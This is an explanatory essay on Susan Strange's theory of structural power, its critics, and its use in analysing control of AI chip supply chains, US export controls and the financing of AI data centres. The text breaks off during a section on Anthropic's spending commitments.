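# Susan Strange's theory of structural power and the control of AI and computing capacity

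## What did Susan Strange mean by structural power?

Susan Strange (1923–1998) was a British scholar who helped found international political economy, the study of how political authority and markets shape each other across borders. She worked as a journalist, then as a researcher at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, before holding the chair of international relations at the London School of Economics from 1978 to 1988. Her best-known idea is structural power, the power to shape the conditions under which others must choose, changing their options without pressuring them directly. She set it out most fully in *States and Markets* (1988). Scholars now use the idea to ask who controls artificial intelligence, particularly the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run it.

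Strange developed the idea of structural power in a debate about whether the United States was in decline. From the 1970s, many American scholars held that their country had lost its hegemony, or dominance over the international system, and blamed that loss for the disorder of the world economy. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, names Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, who linked American decline to the breakdown of international rules, and Robert Keohane, who looked for ways states could cooperate without American leadership. When the political scientist Bruce Russett reviewed the debate in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (1985), Strange was the only author he could find who argued strongly that American power had lasted.

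### Relational and structural power

Strange starts from relational power, the kind that textbooks on international relations usually describe. It is the power of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do, as when Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory in 1940. Structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done", which lets its holder shape the setting in which states, companies and professional people deal with one another. One of her examples is the American way of trading wheat and maize, which let buyers and sellers protect themselves with futures (contracts that fix today the price of a later delivery). Even the Soviet Union followed it when buying grain, without the US government having to order it to.

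Strange thought her colleagues missed a great deal by studying only relational power. She compared this to noticing that a man can knock a woman down but overlooking the law, the customs and the control of family money that make the threat unnecessary. Structural power includes the power "to choose the game as well as to set the rules".

Strange preferred this distinction to the more familiar one between political and economic power, which she found very hard to draw in practice. A government that cannot buy things or command production has almost no political power, and a bank's economic power depends on legal and physical security that only political authority can supply. She thought that companies and the Mafia could hold structural power, as well as states, and she developed her argument about non-state authority further in *The Retreat of the State* (1996).

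### Four structures and a pyramid

In Strange's account, structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. She describes a structure for each, but Haggart and Germain (2025) point out in *Strangely inspired* that she never defines the word "structure". They define it as a set of institutional arrangements that marks off an area of activity and fixes how people normally make decisions in it.

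The security structure consists of the arrangements by which some people protect others from threats, or threaten them. Protectors can demand privileges in return. In Strange's example, the feudal baron and his soldiers kept the peasants safe and took better food, more comfort and the right to make laws and judge disputes. The greater the danger people perceive, the more they will give up for protection, and the more readily they accept the risk that their defenders will turn on them.

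The production structure covers who makes what, for whom, by what method and on what terms. A class that decides these matters can use its position to write constitutions and create legal procedures that rivals find hard to overturn. Strange takes this argument from Marxist writers and adds that production for a world market had extended producers' power across borders, while the territorial limits of state authority did not change.

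The finance structure determines who can create credit, who can obtain it, and the terms on which currencies are exchanged. Strange thought Marxists understood this source of power least, because many still believed that capitalists must accumulate profits before investing. She replied that people in an advanced economy invest credit, which banks and governments can create without saving first, provided that others trust them. In her view, whoever wins that trust controls the economy, whether capitalist or socialist. She doubted that industry could have financed any of the growth of the preceding four or five decades from accumulated profits.

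Power in the knowledge structure belongs to those who can acquire knowledge that others want, deny them access to it, or control the channels that carry it. Priests once held such power over kings. By the 1980s, Strange wrote, technology was the knowledge most in demand because it also strengthens its owner in the other three structures. She calls trade, energy and transport secondary structures because the four primary ones shape them.

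Strange compares the four structures to the triangular faces of a transparent pyramid. Each face touches the other three and helps to hold them up. Dealings between particular states, firms or people take place inside. The pyramid balances on a point, because a flat base would suggest that one structure permanently supports the rest.

Unlike Strange, Robert Cox, another founder of the field, thought that one of the structures underlies the rest. His 1987 book treats production as the basis of social and political power. Strange compared his model to a layer cake, with production at the bottom, world order at the top and the state in between as the political form of whichever class controls production. She argued that knowledge fits this model worst, because power over it may lie partly outside the control of any state.

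Strange's best example against the idea that structural power has a single base is Marshall Aid, the American programme that helped to rebuild Western Europe from 1948. The United States then had the atomic bomb and stronger conventional forces than any power in Europe except the Soviet Union, but military strength could not restart European factories. The Americans also needed food and machinery to send, dollars that everyone would accept, and a belief abroad that they meant to improve the post-war world for others as well as themselves. The example supports her claim that the four sources of power work together. It gives less support to her claim that none of them is more basic than the others. Strange accepts as "undeniably true" that coercive force prevails in the last resort, but answers that few relationships ever reach that point.

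### How structural power changes other people's choices

All four kinds work the same way. The holder can "change the range of choices open to others" without visibly pressing them toward a particular choice. It may give them opportunities they would not otherwise have had, or it may add drawbacks and risks to some of their options. They are still free to choose, but these changes make some choices more likely than before.

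Strange first illustrates structural power with a parent who promises a child a bicycle for studying hard. The example is not very good, because promising one child a reward for one kind of behaviour looks like ordinary relational power. Only the parents' control of the household budget, which backs the promise, is structural. Her example of the oil industry is better.

In the 1950s and 1960s the big oil companies knew how to look for oil and how to sell it. Governments with oil could grant concessions, or rights to drill, in exchange for royalties on what the companies produced. A government could refuse and go without the money, but the royalties were so much larger than any other income it could get that refusal was hardly realistic. The companies therefore got their concessions without having to threaten anyone. A government could also expel a company already there, but most of the others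 saw what happened to Iran in 1951, and later to Indonesia, and judged the consequences too severe.

The producing states could mount a partial challenge to the companies' power over production only after they had learned how the oil business worked and used the royalties to build up their own financial strength. In terms of the pyramid, they used knowledge and finance to weaken the companies' hold on production. The royalties that had tied the governments to the companies also helped them reduce that dependence.

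Strange recommends studying a case like this by looking for its bargains, by which she means the explicit or tacit settlements among states, firms and others that fix the rules of an activity. The oil business of the 1960s depended on several. The seven largest companies maintained a cartel, and each had its own terms with the host states. The US government left the companies largely free of tax as long as they put their profits into exploration. After finding the key bargains, a researcher judges which of them might break and whose choices would change if they did. In the oil case, fast-growing demand and the unexpected resolve of the host states exposed the weak bargains.

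### Had the United States lost its structural power?

Strange used this scheme to answer scholars who argued that American power was declining. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), she found the United States dominant in all four structures. In *States and Markets*, she again argued that the US government and the corporations dependent on it "have not in fact lost structural power in and over the system", though they may have changed their minds about how to use it. She did not expect them to lose it in the foreseeable future.

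The international relations scholar Stefano Guzzini explains the dispute in *Structural power* (1993). A popular theory held that when a dominant state weakens, it provides fewer public goods, such as a stable monetary order. Strange accused her opponents of reversing this theory by inferring weakness from disorder. She thought the United States could provide order but did not want to.

Her evidence for this was poor. Milner and Snyder (1988), in *Lost Hegemony?*, showed that she had misread a crucial table in her 1987 article. The table's figures, from *Business Week*, gave each sector's share of output within the United States, which is why every column adds up to 100 per cent. Strange took them for the American share of world output in each sector and, because they had hardly moved between 1970 and 1985, concluded that there was no decline. The correct data showed the American share of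 world output and exports falling. One congressional study found that the country's trade surplus in high-technology goods had shrunk from $27 billion in 1980 to $4 billion in 1985.

Milner and Snyder did not think that this refuted Strange. Her preferred indicator was production inside the United States plus the production of American-based companies elsewhere, but she had given no figure for it. They found one number that might have helped her: American multinationals had accounted for just over 17 per cent of world exports in 1966, and reportedly for about as much ever since. They could not trace its source, and concluded that she "may be right or wrong". Strange replied in 1988 that the evidence to prove her case could in theory be compiled, but would be too difficult to collect. The online archive of her work describes the exchange as inconclusive and her attitude to evidence as permissive.

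A correct production figure would probably not have settled the matter either, because it measures only how much a country's firms make. Strange's definition concerns who decides the terms on which everybody makes and sells things, and a country could keep that position for a long time while its share of output fell. Milner and Snyder's data therefore don't refute her claim, but the claim also has no obvious test.

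Nearly four decades later, her conclusion has held up better than her table. In *Network and Structural Power*, Drezner (2026) finds that the United States still has the largest share of a closely related kind of power, which comes from controlling the central points of payment systems, technology supply chains and other networks. He expects this power to weaken because Washington now uses it against allies, demands more with it than before, and may be overestimating how long it will last, while rival states build their own networks.

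Drezner's account of Russian gas shows how hard structural power is to assess in advance. Before 2022, policymakers in America, Europe and Russia believed that control of the pipelines gave Russia structural power over Europe. After the invasion of Ukraine, Europe found other suppliers at some economic cost, while Russia could not redirect the gas without new pipelines that would take at least a decade to build. The policymakers had overestimated Russia's power and found this out only when Russia tried to use it.

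### Is it one idea or several?

Guzzini objects to the concept itself, arguing that writers of the time used "structural power" for three different things. Indirect institutional power means getting one's way by changing the rules, as Third World governments tried to do in their dealings with the richer North. Nonintentional power covers the unintended effects an actor has on others. Impersonal power refers to advantages that no actor produces, such as those that owners of capital gain from the ordinary working of markets.

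Guzzini reads Strange as combining rule-changing with unintended effects. He illustrates unintended effects with the European currency crisis of September 1992. Reunification had brought inflation to Germany, and the Bundesbank, the German central bank, raised interest rates to contain it. The higher rates helped set off a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira, and other countries had to make painful adjustments. A theory that counts only intended effects has to treat this as bad luck. Guzzini sides with Strange because such a theory misses what he calls "the tacit power of the strong".

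Guzzini worries that the word "power" is being used to cover too much. If power includes every unintended effect, it is hard to tell apart from human action in general. If it includes every benefit people draw from a system, then a free rider, who gains from the system but has no control over it, counts as powerful. And a power that belongs to nobody is difficult to distinguish from a plain constraint. He therefore proposes keeping "power" for an agent's capacity to bring about effects, intended or not. "Governance" would cover the effects of shared practices and routines that no particular agent controls, including their effects on what people think possible and on who counts as a player. A full analysis needs to cover both and explain how they are linked.

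The split is useful because it makes a writer say whether somebody caused an outcome and could have done otherwise, which the term "structural power" allows one to skip. In the oil case, the companies set the royalties, but no company decided that the world would run on oil. Guzzini also warns, in a point that applies well beyond Strange, that an appeal to power sounds so plausible that it can replace an explanation and end a debate it should have started.

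Carla Norrlöf, who studies the international role of the dollar, has more practical objections. According to Haggart and Germain, she finds no clear benchmarks in Strange's work, especially on currencies, where Strange's categories do not separate political characteristics from economic ones. She also finds no convincing account of how the structures interact. The second objection is fair, because Strange's pyramid shows the structures as touching faces but does not show how much financial strength it takes to shift control of production, or by what steps. Norrlöf's alternative, in *Dollar Hegemony* (2014), is to measure every country's monetary capabilities and currency influence and examine how states convert one into the other.

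Few scholars have put the theory to serious use. Haggart and Germain had an assistant search the holdings of 14 Ontario university libraries for articles from 2000 to 2019 that contained Strange's name, and examined the 884 that were available online. The vast majority cited her only in passing, often in a list of other writers on power. The exception was 2017, when one journal ran a special issue on the knowledge structure. To make the theory usable again, they propose a procedure with four steps:

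1. Find the bargain, by looking at how people negotiate the rules and norms of the activity in question.
2. List the actors with a stake in it, including newcomers and those whom the bargain shuts out.
3. Ask whose interests the bargain serves, how much influence each of the rule-setters has, and which structure's logic prevails.
4. Trace the effects of the bargain in the other structures.

Haggart and Germain try this approach out on finance. In the last three decades of the twentieth century, states negotiated the main bargains in bodies such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and largely controlled who took part. Since then, firms such as PayPal, Meta and Binance have written many of the rules for private digital money, because governments were slow to regulate it. They conclude that authority over credit is moving towards those who control data and technology, and they give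 the knowledge structure a privileged place that it does not have in Strange's pyramid. They describe the exercise as a roadmap and do not claim to have done deep empirical research.

The procedure addresses about half of Norrlöf's complaint. In the fourth step, the researcher must explain how a change in one structure affects another. But in the third step, the researcher must still judge relative influence without a unit to measure it, so two careful people could follow all four steps and disagree about who holds the power.

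## Who holds structural power over AI chips and computing capacity?

At several stages of AI chip production, one or two firms supply almost everyone. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. A firm at a chokepoint can charge high prices, but in Strange's terms it has structural power only if it, or the government it answers to, can also set the conditions under which others make, buy and use the chips.

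### From design software to data centres

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the American-based chip division of Germany's Siemens. Nvidia, also American, designs most accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation in AI, but has no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or contract chipmaker, prints Nvidia's designs on silicon with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the accelerator with data fast enough to keep it working. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the accelerator and memory in one unit. Cloud companies install these units in data centres and rent out access to them.

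Several stages in the supply of AI chips and computing capacity are extremely concentrated, according to *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Ereli's essay *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026) and *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The market shares Ereli cites come from publications dated 2022 to 2024.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home state | Market share | Source |
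|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing of critical minerals | Chinese refiners | China | Controlling position | *Visions of Sovereign AI* |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | *Visions of Sovereign AI* |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | More than 90% | Ereli |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Duopoly | *Visions of Sovereign AI* |
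| AI accelerators | Nvidia | United States | About 88% | Ereli |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States | 75% (all American providers) | CSIS |

ASML has the most complete monopoly, but it does not decide alone who may buy its machines. The Dutch government has never let it ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the US government lobbied for that refusal. SK Hynix and Samsung earn a great deal from memory, but the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has high-bandwidth memory on its export control list, so American officials have a say in where it goes.

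TSMC has more room to set terms. Its capacity remains tight even though it is investing near the top of a range of $52–56 billion, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Because its customers all need that capacity, TSMC can choose whom to serve first. But it has to screen them by American criteria. Under a BIS rule for foundries, it must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a foundry can show this when the chip's designer is not on an approved list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

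Cloud companies set terms by contract, but CSIS finds governments insisting on full operational control of the clouds they use and, in some cases, on majority local ownership. Suppliers have responded by selling "sovereignty" as a product. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concludes that they give buyers more domestic control, but often change how buyers depend on the supplier rather than ending that dependence.

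### American law outside America

The Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms are about as hard to replace as the American ones, but the United States stands apart because its law reaches further abroad. Malkin and He (2023), in *The geoeconomics of global semiconductor value chains*, argue that extraterritoriality, the application of one state's law to conduct outside its territory, is a distinct feature of structural power. They divide it into power in value chains, legal-jurisdictional power and alliance-based power. In their account, the United States acquired its market position and policy tools in the late twentieth century and later used them against Chinese technology firms.

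The United States has used chips as leverage before. *The Endless Chip War* (Kumar, 2026) notes that Washington put pressure on the Japanese chip industry in the mid-1980s and kept chip technology from the Soviet Union. Japan was an ally, which suggests that alliances give the United States power over its allies as well as help against its rivals.

The United Arab Emirates is a current example. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favoured group and eased terms for its government and for approved companies, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips. CEPA reports that officials in Washington had earlier considered letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, and had discussed where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what obligations would come with them.

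The legal element depends on the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under American law if its maker used certain American software or technology, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Advanced foundries depend on American software and equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in a third country may therefore need a licence from Washington, even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added two more rules of this type and put 140 new names on its trade blacklist, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

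By late 2026 the main controls on AI chips were these:

- **Sales to China.** In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and now decides case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the number shipped to American customers. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.
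- **Chinese companies elsewhere.** The licence requirement follows any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this in May 2026. The requirement itself dates from November 2023, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes.
- **Five more countries.** Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned buyers are exempt.
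- **Remote access.** Since the same date, anyone supplying chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, has needed a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing capacity to Chinese-owned companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The January rule covers chips below 21,000 units, so about 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold. The requirement also applies after delivery, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers, even second-hand, needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

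Malkin and He also correctly predicted that resistance from companies would limit this power. Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that it could still sell to China, until BIS tightened the rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it within four months, amid protests from industry and allies, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

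### Chip licences and the navicert

Strange uses a wartime shipping licence, the "navicert", to show how relational power, in this case a warship's power over a merchant ship, can become structural. In both world wars, British and American patrols stopped neutral merchant ships and demanded this certificate, which showed that Allied authorities at the port of origin had approved the voyage and that the cargo was not going to the enemy. Without one, the ship and its cargo could be seized. Traders complied, and the arrangement briefly came to resemble an accepted set of rules. The navicert is a useful comparison for chip licences, though neither Strange nor the other writers cited here make it.

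Both systems act mainly on third parties. BIS can stop Nvidia from selling to China without Malaysia's help, but it needs the remote-access rule to govern a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company. An honest trader complies with either system because paperwork costs less than losing a cargo or a supplier. The January rule even includes an inspection at the port of origin, since a US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

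A navicert covered one voyage, whereas the licence requirement for a chip stays with it and can apply again whenever its use changes. Patrols could seize any cargo, regardless of who had made it, but BIS has jurisdiction only over chips that contain or depend on American technology, so a supply chain that used none would fall outside the system. The chip system also depends on companies reporting honestly, because patrols cannot see who is logged in to a data centre.

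Strange adds that the Allies dropped navicerts because they no longer needed them, not because they had lost command of the sea. The American decision to allow some H200 sales in January 2026 fits this pattern of a state choosing how far to use a power it still has. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule fits it less well, because Washington was giving in to objections.

### Is cutting off a buyer structural power?

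Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a different account in 2019, which they call weaponized interdependence. They argue that globalisation routed most cross-border activity through a small number of hubs, such as the SWIFT messaging system for banks. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Chip controls have both effects, since applicants under the January rule must list remote users located in or owned from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, so BIS learns who is using the chips as well as deciding who gets them.

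Refusing a licence to one named buyer looks like relational power, since one party uses its advantage directly against another. Under a strict definition, it may not count if it only slows a Chinese laboratory down without changing what the laboratory does. The structural part is the lack of another seller, because the refusal would achieve little if the buyer could go elsewhere.

Farrell and Newman explain such refusals better than Strange does, because they specify that a state needs a hub and legal authority over it to carry them out. Strange is more helpful for understanding the many companies that never receive a refusal. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several data centres to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. An operator that separates them has changed its business even though the US government never contacted it.

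There is some early evidence that many are changing course. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reported this figure on 5 December, 16 days after the rule took effect. Some of those deals may still go ahead with a licence, but the figure suggests that the rule quickly changed the choices of companies outside China too.

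### Compute as a fifth structure

Ereli combines Strange's ideas with Farrell and Newman's and applies them to compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Ereli argues that compute has become a fifth structure or, "more precisely", the "material substrate" on which the other four increasingly depend. These claims differ, because a fifth structure would add a face to Strange's pyramid, while a substrate would turn it into the layer cake she objected to in Cox, with compute at the bottom instead of production. Strange would probably have accepted neither claim. In *States and Markets*, she mentions computers in passing as one of the sectors a longer book might have covered, alongside cereals, fish and toys.

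Ereli sorts states into three tiers. The United States and China are the "architects", the European Union, India and the Gulf states are among the aspiring builders, and most other countries are on the periphery. This shows that compute is concentrated, but not that anyone's choices changed. The essay's best case is the Gulf deals of May 2025, in which chips came bundled with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. But Ereli does not examine what the Gulf governments would have done otherwise, or which policies they changed to get the chips. The tiers are also inconsistent. The Gulf states are in the second tier, yet Ereli uses their deals to illustrate what third-tier states must give in return for chips, and a fourth tier appears near the end.

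### Measuring who controls compute

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute try to measure control over AI compute. They examine how much of it is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Their study covers nine public cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

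The nine cloud providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries own such data centres as well as host them. Requiring domestic chips too would exclude most of those European countries, since most of the chips in the study came from Nvidia.

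The near-tie between America and China is misleading, because the census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out smaller local providers and the data centres that AI companies build for themselves. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) comes closer to measuring capacity by weighting 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by investment. Its initial estimate is that American companies operate 48 per cent of the weighted total. The paper also notes that a government with a legal claim on a data centre does not necessarily control it, since control depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

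*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, divides the whole supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. For each element, it records where the supplying firms have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts work on four elements and has firms in one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither the location of the headquarters nor that of the work establishes control by the government.

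The count measures breadth but is a poor measure of leverage. A country gets one position for an element whether it has a monopoly on it or a single minor supplier, so ASML's machines add no more to the Dutch total than a product that a dozen countries make.

The report's findings on policy are more relevant to Strange. Liu and Turobov also examined 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references concerned four elements, including public subsidies and datasets, while a third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. A government that does not know which parts of the AI supply chain it hosts is poorly placed to bargain over them, as the oil states were before they learned the oil business.

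### How far does American dominance extend?

China has tried to escape American control by making its own chips. In mid-2025 a senior US official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. CEPA reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top chip in 2026. Washington considered letting the Emirates alone import nearly as many Nvidia chips each year, and Nvidia's chips are better. So the United States still has a large advantage in the production structure. Its advantage in what people can do with the chips is smaller. In late 2024 and early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could come close to the best Western models at a fraction of the training cost.

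Smuggling is a more immediate problem for BIS. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, more than Huawei's combined production for 2025 and 2026 on the figures above. EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) that U.S. lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion that involved Nvidia. The smuggling weakens the claim that the American government controls access, but it supports the claim that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace, since buyers would not take such risks if they could get equivalent chips at home.

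Rare earths are the strongest evidence against American dominance. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, chipmaking equipment and other products. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that companies abroad would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The rule applied the American technique of extraterritorial licensing to rare earths.

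A few weeks later the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the measure for a year. The United States suspended, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it (Federal Register, 2025). The rule had been in force only since September. The United States has more chokepoints than China and a longer legal reach, but it suspended the rule because China held a position that the United States could not quickly replace.

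## Do AI companies hold structural power of their own, or do governments?

In *States and Markets*, Strange described the US government as sharing structural power with the corporations dependent on it. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), she separated the two, arguing that authority over the world economy had once belonged mainly to states but increasingly lay with others who could bring about outcomes, from multinational companies to criminal networks. States still led in the security structure, but no longer in production, finance or knowledge. Strange thought people overlooked this change because governments intervened in their citizens' lives more than before and so still looked powerful. On this view, many new AI rules would not prove that governments are in control.

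Strange thought that some of the authority states had lost, particularly over international finance, had gone to nobody rather than to companies. Benjamin Cohen, an American political economist who studies money, disagreed. In *The Geography of Money* (1998), he accepted that governments had lost their monopoly over money but argued that markets now did part of the governing. People who can choose between currencies abandon the ones they distrust, and governments change their policies to keep these users. Cohen counts this influence as authority, although nobody holds an office or gives an order.

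In Guzzini's terms, markets as Cohen describes them provide governance, while Strange was looking for someone with the power to decide otherwise. The difference matters most in a crisis. Thousands of separate investors can punish a badly run bank, but they cannot decide together whether to rescue it.

### Companies, states or a coalition?

Shukla (2022), in *Revisiting Structural Power in the Global Economy*, makes the boldest case that companies hold structural power of their own. Multinationals account for a third of world output and two-thirds of trade, and Shukla argues that they now compete with states to set the rules instead of only lobbying them. A company that has spread its production across several countries can press all their governments for trade agreements that suit the whole chain. The governments still negotiate and sign these agreements, but largely on terms the company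 needs.

Shukla's case study of the chipmaker TSMC supports the argument less well than the trade figures do. When the US government began pushing to bring chipmaking home, TSMC raised its American lobbying budget by over 20 per cent in a year, to more than $2.3 million, and planned to spend about $40 billion on factories in Arizona. Shukla reads this as TSMC shaping its future regulation, but the company could equally have been spending to stay on good terms with a government whose export controls help determine which customers it may serve. Shukla also concedes that the populist backlash against multinationals suggests "it is still a world led by states and not firms".

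Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks that technology companies and states now share rule in what he calls a "technopolar" world. His best example, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), comes from the security structure, which Strange left to states. SpaceX's satellite service, Starlink, kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. His refusal was an exercise of relational power, but it mattered so much because Ukraine had no comparable network.

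Bremmer also describes how governments have fought back with export bans and industrial policy, and how some technology leaders then tried to capture the American state instead of escaping it. His claim that no government can move fast enough to rein in AI companies is less convincing, because the American chip rule of November 2026 disrupted cloud companies' plans within weeks.

Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return* (2026), agrees that the big technology companies have structural power but sees no clear sign that the state is retreating. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65 per cent of the world cloud market in 2024, which lets them shape the conditions under which other companies build and sell AI. Bosoer cites the economist Cecilia Rikap (2024), who found that the same three often rank among the top five investors in AI companies that have raised venture capital since the launch of ChatGPT.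 Yet governments have responded to dependence on these companies by demanding more control over their own digital systems. The United States is one of the few that have not, arguably because most of the companies are American and close to its government.

Bosoer adds that companies kept informal embassies in Brussels and Washington in the 1990s, but that Denmark and the European Union have now sent diplomats to Silicon Valley. Sending diplomats is weak evidence of corporate power, since states also send ambassadors to weak countries.

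*US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), by the think tank Common Wealth, describes the government and the technology companies as "frenemies", members of a coalition who also fight each other. President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and the companies have supported him openly. The relationship also has drawbacks for both sides. Nvidia has to give the government 25 per cent of its revenue from selling H200 chips to China, while the government becomes more dependent on cloud systems whose workings it cannot see.

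Common Wealth concludes that this dependence favours the companies. Microsoft's active contracts with the Defense Department were worth just over $1.5 billion in 2025, about half a per cent of its annual revenue, so it could afford to lose them. But contracts are a poor measure of how much a company needs a government, because American cloud companies also want chips, permits for data centres, and protection from foreign taxes. The November chip rule's exemption for American-owned buyers is an advantage that only Washington could give them.

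This kind of need differs from what political scientists call the "structural power of business", which Charles Lindblom and Fred Block each described in 1977. In their account, governments depend on private investment for jobs and taxes, and so avoid policies that might discourage it. They were explaining why governments defer to investors in general, while Strange asks which particular state or company sets the terms for everyone else.

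The coalition account fits the evidence on chips better than the other three do, but it is hard to prove wrong, because the two sides count as friends if the government helps the companies and as frenemies if it hurts them. A fair test needs cases in which the government and the companies wanted different things and one side had to give way.

### Who pays for the data centres?

In Strange's account, investment is financed by credit, so it also depends on confidence. *Susan Strange*, from SPERI, the political economy institute at Sheffield University, reports that she thought modern capitalist economies had let private banks create too much credit. She also warned that confidence takes a long time to build but can disappear quickly.

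AI depends on this kind of confidence because data centres cost far more than the companies that use them currently earn. The money comes from several places:

- **Company cash.** Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, according to Common Wealth, so it can pay for much of its building itself.
- **Bonds.** Even rich companies now borrow as well. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.
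- **Private credit.** These are loans arranged by investment firms instead of banks. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion, still unconfirmed in June 2026, in which Apollo and Blackstone would raise debt for a new company. That company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.
- **Sovereign funds.** Singapore's state investor GIC (2026) was one of two leaders of a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. A later round included Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX, as GIC also reports.
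- **Suppliers.** The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined that later round. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, alongside a promise by Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Forkast reports that AMD is committing up to $5 billion while supplying two gigawatts of chips.

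The private credit deal shows how credit can come before saving. Neither Anthropic nor the new company would need to have $36 billion already. The lenders would put up the money because they expected Anthropic to keep paying for the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, would cover some of the lenders' losses if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

Suppliers that invest in their customers come closest to what Strange meant by power over the finance structure. InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new investment to Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon paid $5 billion at once and tied the other $20 billion to milestones. Amazon therefore helps decide who can obtain credit. A new AI company can look elsewhere for money, but few other investors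 can also offer it chips.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made its side of these bargains unusually visible. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, gives its third-quarter results and total future spending commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments are roughly 13 times Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

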